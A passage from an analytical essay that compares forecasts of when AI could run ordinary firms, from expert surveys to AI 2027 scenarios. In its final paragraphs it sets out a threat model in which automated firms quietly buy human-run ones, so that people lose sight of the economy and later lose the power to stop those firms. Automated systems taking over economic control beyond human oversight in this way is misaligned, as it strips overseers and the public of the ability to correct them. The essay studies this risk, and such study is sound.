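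*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and people with a record of accurate predictions ("superforecasters"), gives much later dates. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median date is 2047. The survey closed in May, six months before METR's report, and the panel may have been too cautious even then. Its experts expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR had already added a model that managed 3.1 hours.

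| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | Main difference from running an ordinary firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI better than the best humans at every mental task | December 2027 | Demands far more ability than most firms need |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace | Covers only programming |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown | Covers only AI research |
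| Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Sets a high standard but leaves out physical work |

AI could run some firms long before it met the Institute's definition, and still be unable to run others afterwards. A plumbing supplier, for example, doesn't need a brilliant AI researcher or a lawyer in the top tenth of the profession, but it does need someone to lift the pipes. The forecasts also differ in what they assume about politics. The AI Futures Project leaves out deliberate slowdowns, whereas the Institute's panel forecast what it expected to happen, including anything governments do. Critch's *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* puts most of the handover between 2030 and 2040, which would fit the fast case if AI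 could run ordinary firms by about 2030.

Economists' forecasts measure output instead. In RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, an economy in which AI agents replace workers is about 3.6 times as large by 2045 as one in which AI only assists them. The most extreme case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP 32% higher by 2030. Under either forecast, humans could still lose sight of the economy early, because an automated firm can buy a human-run one without changing output. Automated firms could therefore take over much of an economy while its growth looked ordinary.

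### What the starting date depends on

The gap between 2027 and 2050 is longer than the whole middle case, so the start date is at least as uncertain as anything after it. It depends first on whether AI can handle long, untidy work as well as it handles tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it can't. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the popular forecasts imply, and at OpenAI the difference grew between June and October 2026. Running a firm is closer to long, untidy work, which Luna, the AI shop manager, had trouble with, than to a test with a clear right answer.

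When the process starts also depends on how much AI speeds up its own improvement, which METR tried to measure at Anthropic. If AI systems soon do most of the research, they may fix weaknesses such as poor memory within months. If they mainly get better at tasks that a computer can mark, the AI shop manager may improve much more slowly than the test scores.

Robots affect the date differently in each industry. Forethought expects physical work to be automated after mental work because there is less data on it and the real world is harder to handle. AI might therefore run an insurance broker years before it could run a steel mill, so machine-only plant would start growing later than market share. In the fast case, if that delay were five years, people would still lose sight of the firms in year 1.7 but would keep the power to stop them until year 11.5.
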